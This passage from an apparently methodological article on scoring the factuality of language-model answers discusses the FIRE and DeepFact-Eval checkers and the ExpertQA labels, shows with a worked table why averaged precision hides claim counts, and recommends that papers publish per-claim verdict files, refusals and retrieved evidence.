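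|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on true items | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| F1 on false items | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

In the published table, FIRE appears to do worse than a constant answer on true items and much better on false ones. When both are scored in the same units, FIRE does somewhat better than the constant answer on true items and no better on false ones.

ExpertQA contains questions written by experts and answers from language models. Annotators rated each sentence of the answers on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", with "unsure" in the middle. The scale measures how confident the annotator was, not how many of the sentence's claims are true. A rating of "probably correct" could mean that one detail looked doubtful or that the annotator wasn't sure about any of the sentence, so no cutoff on this scale is equivalent to the all-or-nothing rule.

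Huang and colleagues avoided choosing a cutoff by using only the two extreme ratings, with 100 sentences from each. DeepFact-Eval matched 55% of these labels; always giving the same answer would have matched 50%. Of its 90 disagreements, 14 concerned sentences with nothing to verify, such as a suggestion that the user narrow the question. Experts relabeled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. The low agreement is therefore probably due more to problems with the labels than with the checker. However, such disagreements are hard to settle because ExpertQA doesn't record the reasons for its labels.

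### What a paper must publish

A published average isn't enough to calculate a score under another rule. Suppose two models each write two responses:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 2 of 2 claims supported | 18 of 18 claims supported |
| Second response | 9 of 18 claims supported | 1 of 2 claims supported |
| Average precision | 75% | 75% |
| Pooled precision | 55% | 95% |
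| Average F1@10 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Knowing only that both models average 75% isn't enough to work out either of the last two rows. The claim counts would be enough for those rows, but not for a sentence-level score, which also depends on which sentences contain the unsupported claims. Suppose the 18 claims in Model X's second response come from six sentences with three claims each. The nine unsupported claims could all be in three sentences or be spread across all six, so between zero and three sentences would pass a rule that requires every claim in a sentence to be supported.

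The remedy is to publish one row for every extracted claim. For the Curie response, part of the file might look like this:

| Response | Sentence | Claim | Verdict | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | Contradictory | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | Marie Curie disliked train journeys. | Inconclusive | Yes |
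| 1 | 4 | No claim extracted | None | None |
| 2 | None | The model declined to answer | None | None |

The sentence numbers let others apply any of the aggregation rules. Fact-checkers that read one sentence at a time already have these numbers, but FaStFact and VeriFastScore extract claims from longer passages and would have to record which sentence each claim came from. Some claims draw on two sentences and need both numbers.

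The verdicts should be the original, unmerged ones, because readers can't separate "contradictory" from "inconclusive" once the two have been combined. The verdicts should also include "irrelevant" and "unverifiable", which many systems drop before calculating a score.

Sentences and responses without claims need their own rows in the file, since otherwise no one can tell whether they scored 0 or were excluded. The file should also distinguish refusals from technical failures. In Amatya and colleagues' study, ten of 748 FactGRPO responses contained no answer because they ended before the model had finished reasoning. The team excluded those prompts for every model, which kept the comparison fair, and reported how many they had excluded.

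A paper should also state K and how its authors chose it, the exact set of prompts, the versions of the extractor and verifier, and the date of the search. Amatya and colleagues ask for claim counts and refusal rates alongside every score, and for code that matches the paper. The retrieved evidence is worth publishing too, because search results change. Without the original passages, nobody can tell whether a different verdict comes from a better verifier or a different web page.
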